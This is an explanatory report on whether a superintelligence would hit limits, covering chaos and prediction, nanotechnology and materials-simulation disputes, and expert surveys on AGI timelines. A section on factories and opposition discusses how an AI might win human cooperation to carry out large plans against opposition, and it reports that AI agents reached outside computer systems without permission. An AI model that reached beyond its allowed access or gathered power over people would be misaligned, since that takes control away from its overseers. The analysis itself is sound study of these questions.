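An agent often doesn't need to predict the details. Insurers can't predict who will have a car crash next year, but they know roughly how many people will. Molecular motion is chaotic, but chemists mostly want averages, such as how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Leaving out detail can even improve a forecast. In a simple artificial system that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested, models trained only on the large, slow variables had about one-seventh the error of models trained on all the variables.

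Heninger and Johnson accept that averages are often predictable and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. But they point out that in some chaotic systems the averages change unpredictably too. Averages also don't help when a single event matters, such as whether a hurricane hits a particular city in September.

In a contest, an agent needs only to predict better than its rivals. A machine that measured the pinball to within an atom's width could predict about 12 bounces, while a person who measured it to within a hair's width could predict three. The machine would have a large advantage from the fourth bounce to the twelfth, but neither would have any after that. An electricity trader whose weather forecasts reached two days further than everyone else's would have a similar advantage. One reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* commented that there can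 be ample room to outperform humans even though no machine could be omniscient.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that, because long-term prediction is difficult, people with AI advisers could compete with a superintelligence. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose jobs involve longer-term goals. AI Impacts doubts their conclusion, arguing that people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. The Swedish data may also just show that leaders need charm as well as intelligence.

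### Brains, markets and wars

Much of what a superintelligence might want to predict involves people, and the evidence for chaos is much weaker there than in pinball.

| System | Evidence of chaos | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified pinball | Follows from geometry | Proved |
| Weather | Physics-based models and decades of forecasts | Established, but the length of the limit is in dispute |
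| Single neurons | Laboratory experiments and models | Established in some conditions |
| Whole brains | Clear in epileptic seizures | Disputed for normal activity |
| Road traffic | Models borrowed from fluid mechanics, and studies of traffic flow | Good for some conditions |
| Financial markets | Statistical studies | Weak, because chaos is hard to tell from noise |
| Wars and whole societies | Simple models and historical anecdotes | Mostly analogy |

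One of the clearest experiments on chaos in the nervous system measured the retina's response to a flashing light. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above nine, its response repeats only every second flash, above 12 every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. AI Impacts infers from results like this that even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original within about a second, at least where the brain's activity is chaotic.

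If so, an AI couldn't find the perfect argument by testing thousands of sentences on an exact simulation of its listener. But persuasion doesn't require such a simulation, since the AI in the persuasion trials changed thousands of people's minds without one. Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain could make human-level AI harder to build. But an AI doesn't have to reproduce any particular brain, and a reader of their post argues that a computer could use a random number generator to get whatever benefit the brain gets from chaos.

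Markets are hard to predict because traders who find a pattern in prices trade on it until it disappears, a process that has little to do with chaos. This limits how much all traders together can gain from prediction, but the first to find a pattern can still profit from it.

War seems chaotic because small accidents can have large consequences. In 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near an assassin, and a world war began within weeks. Historians disagree about whether war would have come anyway, and there is no way to test it. In 1991 James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation studied a simple computer model of a battle in which both sides called in reinforcements under fixed rules. The outcome could be chaotic, and giving one side more troops sometimes made it lose. It is unknown whether real battles behave this way.

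In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment that in effect reran a very small society several times. Over 14,000 people could download songs by unknown bands, and many of them belonged to one of eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups, although the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Early accidents clearly mattered, but the experiment didn't show the exponential growth of small errors that defines chaos.

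Nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for politics or war, so no one can calculate a prediction horizon for them as Heninger did for pinball. In forecasting tournaments, superforecasters could predict much further ahead than ordinary forecasters, which suggests that ordinary forecasters were far from any such limit. Much of the uncertainty in a war comes from secrets, such as the other side's plans and the state of its weapons. Better spying and reasoning can reduce this uncertainty.

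## Engineering arguments about what a superintelligence could build and control

Engineers avoid much of nature's unpredictability by building things that behave regularly. Nobody can forecast next year's weather, but a good bridge will stand up in nearly all of it. So someone can accept every limit on prediction and still hold the near-physical-limit view. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for that view has four steps:

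1. Physics permits technologies far beyond ours.
2. Living cells show that some of them work.
3. A superintelligence would search the possible designs much better than people or evolution have.
4. It needs only one design that works, and it may find kinds of design that we don't know exist.

### Machines inside cells

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares use examples from biology to show that physics allows tiny factories that copy themselves and follow instructions. The protein kinesin hauls cargo along fibres inside nerve cells, taking up to 200 steps a second. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. Ribosomes in cells read genetic instructions and link amino acids into almost any protein.

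Human technology already outdoes biology in many ways. Aircraft, for example, can carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds. Yudkowsky and Soares put this down to how slowly and blindly evolution works. If a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of $s$, it takes about

$$t \approx \frac{2 \ln N}{s}$$

generations to spread through a population of $N$. With an advantage of 3%, which is large for a mutation, that is 768 generations in a population of 100,000 and 921 in a population of a million. (The site gives 2,763 for a million, which is the figure for a 1% advantage.)

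Evolution also rarely makes several changes at once if each is useless alone. An engineer could run a nerve directly from a giraffe's brain to its larynx, but the actual nerve runs all the way down the neck and back up, a detour inherited from fish, which have no necks.

Evolution has also made little use of strong materials. The forces that keep a protein folded are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. In 1998 Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a hollow sphere of diamond or sapphire a thousandth of a millimetre across, which would hold gas at 1,000 atmospheres. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Nobody knows how to make one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design might not work.

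Cells are good evidence that molecular machines can work in warm water, but much weaker evidence about machines made of diamond, which cells don't build.

### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky's *Strong uncontainability* illustrates an unknown route with the problem of keeping a house cool. Someone from the tenth century might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. Given the complete plans for an air conditioner, the same person would see no reason why it should cool anything, because they don't know how a gas's pressure affects its temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. A superintelligence might similarly have options that we would fail to recognise even with the plans in front of us. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* compares our position to that of someone in the eleventh century looking at the twenty-first.

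The argument applies only to what Yudkowsky calls rich domains. *Rich domain* defines these as areas where there are too many possible strategies for us to search and the known rules don't let us rule out success. Human psychology is probably a rich domain, unlike noughts and crosses.

Known physics still rules out a great deal. *Strong uncontainability* acknowledges that even an arbitrarily clever chemist can't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions, and adds that the absence of visible aliens is weak evidence against faster-than-light travel. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence's inventions may look familiar because they would have to obey the same physical laws as ours. Its power stations would still need a source of energy and a way to move it to where it is useful.

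The air conditioner itself shows how both sides can be right. The most heat that any machine can remove per unit of work is

$$\frac{T_{\text{in}}}{T_{\text{out}} - T_{\text{in}}},$$

with temperatures in kelvins. For a room at 24°C on a 35°C day, that is $297/11$, or 27. Good air conditioners manage about 4. Nobody in the tenth century could have imagined the machine, but we can say that no successor will be more than about seven times as efficient under those conditions. We have no comparable formula for what a drug could do to ageing or an argument to a voter, so surprises are more likely there.

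### How confident Yudkowsky and Soares are

In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares call the technologies in their book's final scenario speculative. But they consider it "an easier call" that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits.

They think it is "almost certainly possible" for genes to encode tiny arms that move individual atoms. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work out how to build much more advanced molecular machines, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and don't expect testing to take very long. They don't claim that the first AI systems smarter than people could do this, and they say their book's main argument doesn't depend on it. They give no numerical probabilities for these judgements.

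They also point out that people who said a physically possible feat would never happen have often been wrong, as with flight. But the historical record can only disprove such predictions, since a feat that nobody has achieved might still be achieved later. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, for example, and nobody has built a commercial fusion power station.

Having many possible designs helps only if each has a reasonable chance of working. Suppose a design takes $k$ steps to build, each step works first time with probability $q$, and there are $m$ independent designs. The chance that at least one works without any repairs is

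$$P = 1 - \left(1 - q^k\right)^m.$$

If $q$ is 90%, a single 20-step design works 12% of the time, and ten such designs give a 73% chance of at least one success. With 100 steps, an even chance requires about 26,000 designs. The designs may also depend on the same missing fact, in which case they would all fail.

Testing each step and retrying when it fails avoids this problem, but takes time and equipment. A superintelligence that can't experiment much would have to get nearly every step right by thinking.

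### Ways to need fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for experimental results. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, they list ways to shorten the wait. A clever scientist may find the answer in old data, run many quick but unreliable tests at once, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. People already work this way when tests are expensive. Designers of space probes think carefully before launch, whereas programmers can try things and fix what breaks.

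A designer can also build something that works whichever theory is true. In 1977 American engineers launched a GPS test satellite with a clock correction, based on Einstein's theory of relativity, that they could switch on later. They ran the clock without the correction for about 20 days, found that the theory's prediction was right, and switched it on.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of doing without new data is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers first tested its prediction about starlight in 1919, some years after he published it. But the theory already explained a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and Yudkowsky and Soares think careful reasoners could have accepted it on that evidence.

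Tom Zahavy, an AI researcher, uses the same history to argue that current AI lacks something Einstein had. AI models learn by reducing the error in their predictions, and in his view Newton's physics left Einstein almost no error to reduce. In The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that it could come up with them. If he is right, one type of algorithm has this limit, but no law of physics imposes it, since Einstein's brain came up with those assumptions.

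### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim about data in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the leading one, by the third frame of a falling apple. In the story, a civilisation of geniuses spends ten years on each picture it receives from another universe, and works out that universe's physics from a handful of them. His point is that people extract far less from their observations than is theoretically possible.

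Three frames are the minimum needed to measure acceleration. If the apple's heights are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the frames are a time $\Delta t$ apart, then

$$a = \frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{(\Delta t)^2}.$$

At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 1.1 cm farther in the second interval than in the first. This difference gives one estimate of the acceleration and no way to check it.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the claim in 2023 and argued that the frames don't contain the evidence needed. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of

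$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons.}$$

A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard as the gravity of a neighbouring apple does. During a half-second fall, that gravity would move each apple by about a thirtieth of an atom's width, so a webcam would show two apples falling side by side with no sign of attraction. On its face, this is evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to assume an enormous unseen mass below the picture, and it would be simpler to suppose that things just accelerate downwards.

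The difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions is smaller still, at most about one part in a billion for a falling apple. Astronomers detected the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds a century, only after many decades of precise observation. The AI couldn't even be sure that it was watching the real world. titotal reveals at the end of the article that the apple and grass shown to readers were computer graphics, made without either theory of gravity.

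One reply is that the equations of general relativity are short and a picture can hold millions of bits, more than enough to pick out a short theory. But *That Alien Message* itself acknowledges that a bit carries no information about something it is uncorrelated with, so a million pixels that would look the same under two theories can't help anyone choose between them.

A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim still holds. One of the alternatives titotal lists is that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Einstein's path to general relativity began with the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside a closed room. An AI that took the spaceship seriously might well reach his theory as one possibility among many, but to engineer anything, it would need to know which possibility is true.

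The example also has little direct bearing on a real AI, which could read about general relativity in a textbook, though it is more relevant to subjects that no textbook covers.

### Calculating materials from first principles

Knowing the laws of physics isn't enough if the calculations take too long. A standard problem in computational physics, titotal's field, is to predict a material's band gap, a range of energies its electrons can't have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and is essential to how transistors work.

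In principle, researchers need to solve only one equation, Schrödinger's. Its solution assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. If a computer divides each of the three dimensions of space into $K$ points, then $N$ electrons require

$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. With only ten points in each dimension, that makes $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Every further electron multiplies the total by a thousand. Better exact methods exist, but the work still grows exponentially.

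Physicists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory replaces the full solution with the density of the electrons, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. The theory needs a correction term that nobody knows exactly, and the simplest approximation of it can make calculated band gaps too small by a factor of two or more. A more accurate method, called GW, was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide in one set of tests. The last column of the table below shows the effect that Forethought's 13 orders of magnitude from better software would have.

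| Method | Error in band gaps | Growth of the work | Effect of $10^{13}$ times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution on the grid above | Only from the coarseness of the grid | 1,000 times per extra electron | About 4 more electrons |
| Simplest density functional theory | Up to a factor of two or more | $N^3$ | About 21,500 times as many electrons |
| GW | Around 10% | $N^4$ | About 1,800 times as many electrons |

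Even the approximations can be slow. If the simplest method takes a minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, 10,000 electrons would take almost two years with the simplest method and 19,000 years with GW.

There are mathematical reasons to doubt that any method will always be both fast and accurate. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that a fast way to find the exact correction term in every case would also solve problems that researchers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. Their proof doesn't rule out fast methods that work for most useful materials. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a neural network on very accurate calculations for small molecules, and used it to make density functional theory much more accurate for similar molecules. Their training data came mostly from computation, so computation can sometimes replace experiments here.

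Even perfect calculation could not supply every fact about a particular object. The band gap of a real piece of silicon depends on its temperature and impurities, and someone has to measure both.

### What AlphaFold needed

Protein folding once looked like another calculation that would take too long. A detailed simulation needs steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating one millisecond of folding takes about $10^{12}$ steps. In a comment on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, Yudkowsky recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold.

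In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most proteins in an international test, typically placing the protein's backbone to within about the width of an atom. Instead of simulating the folding, it drew on what it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and from the genetic sequences of related proteins in many species. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, repeating the measurements alone would cost about $17 billion.

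AlphaFold supports both sides. It made many experiments unnecessary, even though it is far short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who now thinks a superintelligence couldn't predict how nanomachines would behave would have said the same about proteins and been wrong. But AlphaFold could replace experiments only because it was trained on the results of many earlier ones. It is also less reliable for flexible parts of proteins, and predicting a protein's structure is easier than predicting everything it will do in a cell.

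Protein design gives a rough measure of how far better models reduce the need for tests. A common task is to invent a protein that sticks to a chosen target. If a share $p$ of designs work, a laboratory that wants a 99% chance of at least one success has to test

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln (1-p)}$$

designs, assuming that they succeed or fail independently.

| Method | Share of designs that worked | Tests needed |
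|---|---|---|
| Earlier physics-based method | About 0.2% | About 2,300 |
| RFdiffusion (2023) | 19% | 22 |
| BindCraft (2025) | 46% on average | 8 |

The teams used different targets, some much harder than others, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, AI has cut the number of tests needed by a factor of a hundred or more, without eliminating them. Sticking to a target is also one of the easier tasks to design a protein for. Designed enzymes, which have to speed up a chemical reaction, usually work less well than natural ones.

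### The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

The most ambitious technology in this debate is molecular nanotechnology, which would build things by putting atoms or small molecules exactly where the designer wants them. Eric Drexler made the technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed mechanosynthesis, in which tiny machines press reactive molecules together at chosen points. *If Anyone Builds It* compares ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks, and mechanosynthesis to placing the bricks one at a time.

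Drexler tried to make conservative assumptions. For example, he analysed computers with sliding diamond rods because their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronic ones. He also described gears of a few thousand atoms and factories that could copy themselves in about an hour.

Copying is essential to the idea because atoms are so small. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, pointed out that a machine placing a billion atoms a second would take

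$$\frac{6 \times 10^{23}}{10^9} = 6 \times 10^{14} \text{ seconds,}$$

about 19 million years, to assemble 12 grams of carbon. If the machine could copy itself, 60 doublings would produce about $10^{18}$ machines, which together could do the job in less than a thousandth of a second.

Smalley thought such machines were impossible, and in 2001 he gave two reasons. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. A reaction involves many atoms near the one that moves, and a machine would need more "fingers" to control them all than could fit in the space. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem. An atom might bond to the tool and not come off.

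Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers. They would hold one reactive molecule and push it into place, much as enzymes and ribosomes bring molecules together. Smalley replied in 2003 that enzymes work in water and can't make things like steel or crystals of silicon, and he asked what chemistry would do the same job without water. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that proteins already make things that aren't protein, such as bone and wood. They argue that better tools could follow in stages, with each generation building the next.

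Later experiments support Drexler's basic principle, but not the factories he proposed. In 2003 researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, using only mechanical force. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in order, as a ribosome does. The molecule took about 12 hours to make each link, while a ribosome makes about 20 a second. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile such manufacturing might become, and called for experiments.

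Practitioners say simulations are still far from able to guide construction. The reactions Drexler proposed depend on small differences in energy, which fast methods often get wrong. Standard approximations also poorly model the weak attraction between nearby surfaces, which strongly affects how tiny moving parts behave. Simulations can take days or weeks and still disagree with laboratory results. Researchers could train an AI to do better, but they have no training data comparable to the protein database, because hardly anyone has built and measured such parts.

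*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* predicts that even a superintelligence would need good laboratories, many prototypes and probably years of work to build nanomachines. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because other people have thoroughly tested every chip on it, but nanomachines have no tested parts.

One reply beneath that article is that a designer needs demanding physics calculations only for the basic parts, and can treat each part as a unit with known behaviour. Another reply quotes Drexler's observation that people built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. A design with large safety margins can tolerate inaccurate predictions. Freitas's blood cell, for instance, would hold its gas at a hundredth of the pressure he thought the shell could withstand.

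These replies make it likely that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people would, but they don't show that it could skip experiments at the start, when nobody has measured the basic parts. Nothing in the dispute rules out very advanced nanotechnology eventually, but the belief that testing would not take long is the least supported part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case.

### Factories, people and opposition

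A finished design still has to be manufactured. TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024, although it already made the same kind of chip in Taiwan. The factory needed machines from specialised suppliers, thousands of workers, permits, water and electricity. Workers also learn much of manufacturing by doing it.

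For now, an AI system depends on people to run power stations, repair machines and make chips. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* lists developments that could change this over several decades, including highly automated factories and robots that can do most human physical work. Until then, an AI would need people's cooperation for any large project.

An AI can get cooperation by paying people, persuading them, or being useful to them. Each method has limits. Governments can freeze bank accounts, and in the persuasion trials most of the effect of a single conversation had faded within months. Political leaders have usually relied on personal loyalty, which might be harder to win through a screen. But companies and governments already use contracts and wages to get thousands of strangers to work together, and an AI could do the same. People also don't completely control how much access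 AI has. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had reached outside computer systems without permission.

Opposition makes every part of a plan harder. A bridge designer can count on steel behaving the same way tomorrow, but an opponent who discovers a plan will change tactics to defeat it. The planner then has to keep resources in reserve and gather new information, and may lose access to whatever the plan depended on.

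Chess gives some idea of how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that a missing pawn lowers a player's rating by about 200 points, so an engine rated 3,500 would play at about 1,500 without its queen and lose to any grandmaster. By the same rule, a missing rook, worth five pawns, would leave it at about 2,500. The chess engine Leela's results without a rook roughly match that figure in slow games, but are about 400 points higher in blitz. People facing a much faster machine might be in the same position as Leela's blitz opponents, unless they can make it wait for something physical, such as a delivery or a signature.

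Many projects would meet little opposition. Governments and companies may gladly build what a superintelligence designs if it offers them cheap electricity or better medicine. The main limit would then be how fast people and machines can build, which depends partly on the choices people make. Exyte, a company that builds chip factories, estimates that a factory takes about 38 months to build in the United States and 19 in Taiwan.

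## Surveys of what experts expect

No superintelligence exists to test, so much of the argument over what one could build rests on judgement. Several groups have therefore surveyed large numbers of experts. They have mostly asked when AI will reach some level, usually a human one. The only evidence these answers give about an upper limit on AI's capabilities is the share of experts who think that level is out of reach. A few questions are about what would happen after AI reaches it.

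### Whether current methods will reach AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published the best-known result in its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The panel's 24 researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, alongside a survey of 475 people. In the survey, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, according to TechSpot. The Decoder reported that 67% of the respondents came from academia and 53% from North America.

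This survey supports the early-plateau view more clearly than any other, but its question covers only one route to AGI. Someone who expects a new method to produce a superintelligence in 2035 could still have answered "very unlikely". Methods have also changed since the survey, so the 76% may have been right about the methods of 2024 even if methods developed from them reach AGI.

In a smaller poll, held from 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 authors of AI papers whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. AGI here meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of these respondents, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental discovery, 26.2% thought current methods might be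 enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. Only 3.9% considered AGI unachievable, while 22.3% thought it already existed.

With 103 answers, the 52.4% figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The drop from 76% to 52.4% also doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds, because the two surveys used different questions and different respondents. But doubts about current methods are clearly common, and very few of the doubters in the Cybernews poll believed that machines can never match people.

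### When machines could do every task

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys. It has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It mainly asks when they expect "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is well above AGI as this report uses the term. AI Impacts also asks a second version of the question, about when machines could fully automate every occupation.

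| Answers collected | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

These years come from combining many individual forecasts, all of which assume that science continues without a major disruption. The combined forecast can span a wide range of years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

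The last two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, yet the latest dates are 56 years apart. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the fourth survey, reports that the researchers who ran it don't know why the gap is so large. Some respondents may think a job includes things that no list of tasks captures, such as responsibility and trust. Others may not have noticed that one answer implies the other. A headline that gives only the first date leaves out the later one. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts called its own figure of 2059 biased because it ignored the later answers.

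AI Impacts collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The respondents therefore had not seen any of the results from 2026, such as a model scoring 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at these conferences. Those researchers know the newest systems best, but they also have the most reason to believe in them.

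### What would follow human-level AI

Three of AI Impacts' questions relate more closely to a ceiling on AI capabilities. The first describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development. In the 2023 wording, this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. Respondents (299 in 2023) rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The 2016 column comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

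| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In both surveys, seven years apart, 29% of respondents leaned towards the argument and about half leaned against it. Over the same period the expected date of HLMI moved 14 years closer, so researchers seem to have changed their minds about how soon machines would match people, but not about what would happen next.

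The second question allows more time. Respondents assume that HLMI exists and estimate how likely it is that global technological progress will then speed up dramatically. In 2016 the median estimates were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. These results are compatible with the doubts in the table, since someone can expect a huge acceleration over a generation but not over five years, but they are much harder to reconcile with the low-returns view.

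On the third question, how far machines would surpass humans, AI Impacts reported that in 2022 the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of HLMI. Of the questions in these surveys, this one comes closest to addressing the upper limit of AI capability. But "vastly" is not quantified, so a respondent imagining a thousand copies of a very good surgeon could give the same answer as one imagining a machine near the limits of physics.

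Interviews can reveal reasoning that a percentage doesn't show. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews in which researchers mostly expected AI tools to first make every researcher faster, then take over parts of a project, and finally run whole cycles of research alone. All but two participants were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as though it followed naturally from that last stage, though they differed widely about when it would happen and how fast it would be. Their willingness to discuss an explosion doesn't mean they believed it would happen, and the interviews don't show how capable they thought AI would become if it did.

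Experts' answers about AI risk also provide some indirect evidence of how capable they think AI could become. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 51% of 1,489 respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Many of them presumably think machines could become capable enough to overpower humanity. But people could also cause such a disaster by misusing a weaker system, so the figure provides little evidence about the upper limit of AI capability.

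### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises the answers from its most relevant round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale to the public and cost no more than five times as much as the professional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave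 the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Treating the medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%,$$

and it reaches 50% around 2057. The remaining 20% covers several possibilities, including a permanent ceiling below this level, slow progress, a catastrophe, and a panel that can't agree on what it is looking at. It is therefore an upper limit on how much weight the median expert gives to a ceiling that lasts until 2100.

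Another question asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

| Level in 2040 | Experts' average probability | Superforecasters' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
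| 10, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The most popular answer is the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor make in *AI as Normal Technology*. But experts gave the same 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined, which go far beyond what the low-returns view allows. The scale also measures AI's effect on society, which depends on adoption and access as well as capability. The panel's forecast dates for AGI imply that it will probably not exist in 2040, so most of these answers describe a world without it.

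The panelists disagree more than their average forecasts show. In a 2025 round, the institute asked them to estimate the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the top quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more and the bottom quarter at 30% or less.

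The Forecasting Research Institute sometimes asks its panelists to predict what other panelists will say, and the answers are easy to misread. Its report on the panel originally gave the chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030 as 23%, which the institute corrected after criticism from titotal and others. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. A person could make that prediction while being almost certain that the scenario would not happen.

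### How earlier forecasts turned out

The question about the Millennium Prize Problems has already had a partial test. In November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the seven problems, that he had found with Claude. If that counts as a solution by AI, it came 14 years before the deadline. An expert who said 81% would then get a Brier score of 0.036, and one who said 30% would get 0.49, about twice as bad as answering 50%.

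The panel also underestimated progress on long tasks. In the spring 2026 round, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% reliability on METR's test took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected the figure to reach eight hours by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. If it kept doubling every four months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, it would get there from 3.1 hours in

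$$4 \times \log_2 \frac{8}{3.1} \approx 5.5 \text{ months.}$$

The Forecasting Research Institute has itself said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Impacts respondents have also moved their dates earlier. The largest change was between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released and the expected date for HLMI came 12 years closer. The 2023 respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could download a language model and fine-tune it without help. The agents that did all the engineering for two unpublished AI papers in July 2026 could very probably do that already.

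In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd in his own forecasts from March 2025. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and it would have been reasonable to expect anything they promised in six months to take between six and 18.

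Todd chose which forecasts to score, and people who habitually predict fast progress look accurate when progress is fast. The errors are also about how quickly AI advances, so these results are a good reason to distrust the panels' dates but a much weaker reason to think the panels underestimate the limit of what AI could do.

### Which views the answers fit

The AAAI result fits the view that the methods of 2024 will plateau early, and the Cybernews poll suggests that many researchers still think something fundamental is missing. Very few of them expect machines to remain less capable than people forever. The Cybernews poll defined superintelligence as a system far better than the best experts in many fields. In that poll, 5.9% thought it already existed, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years.

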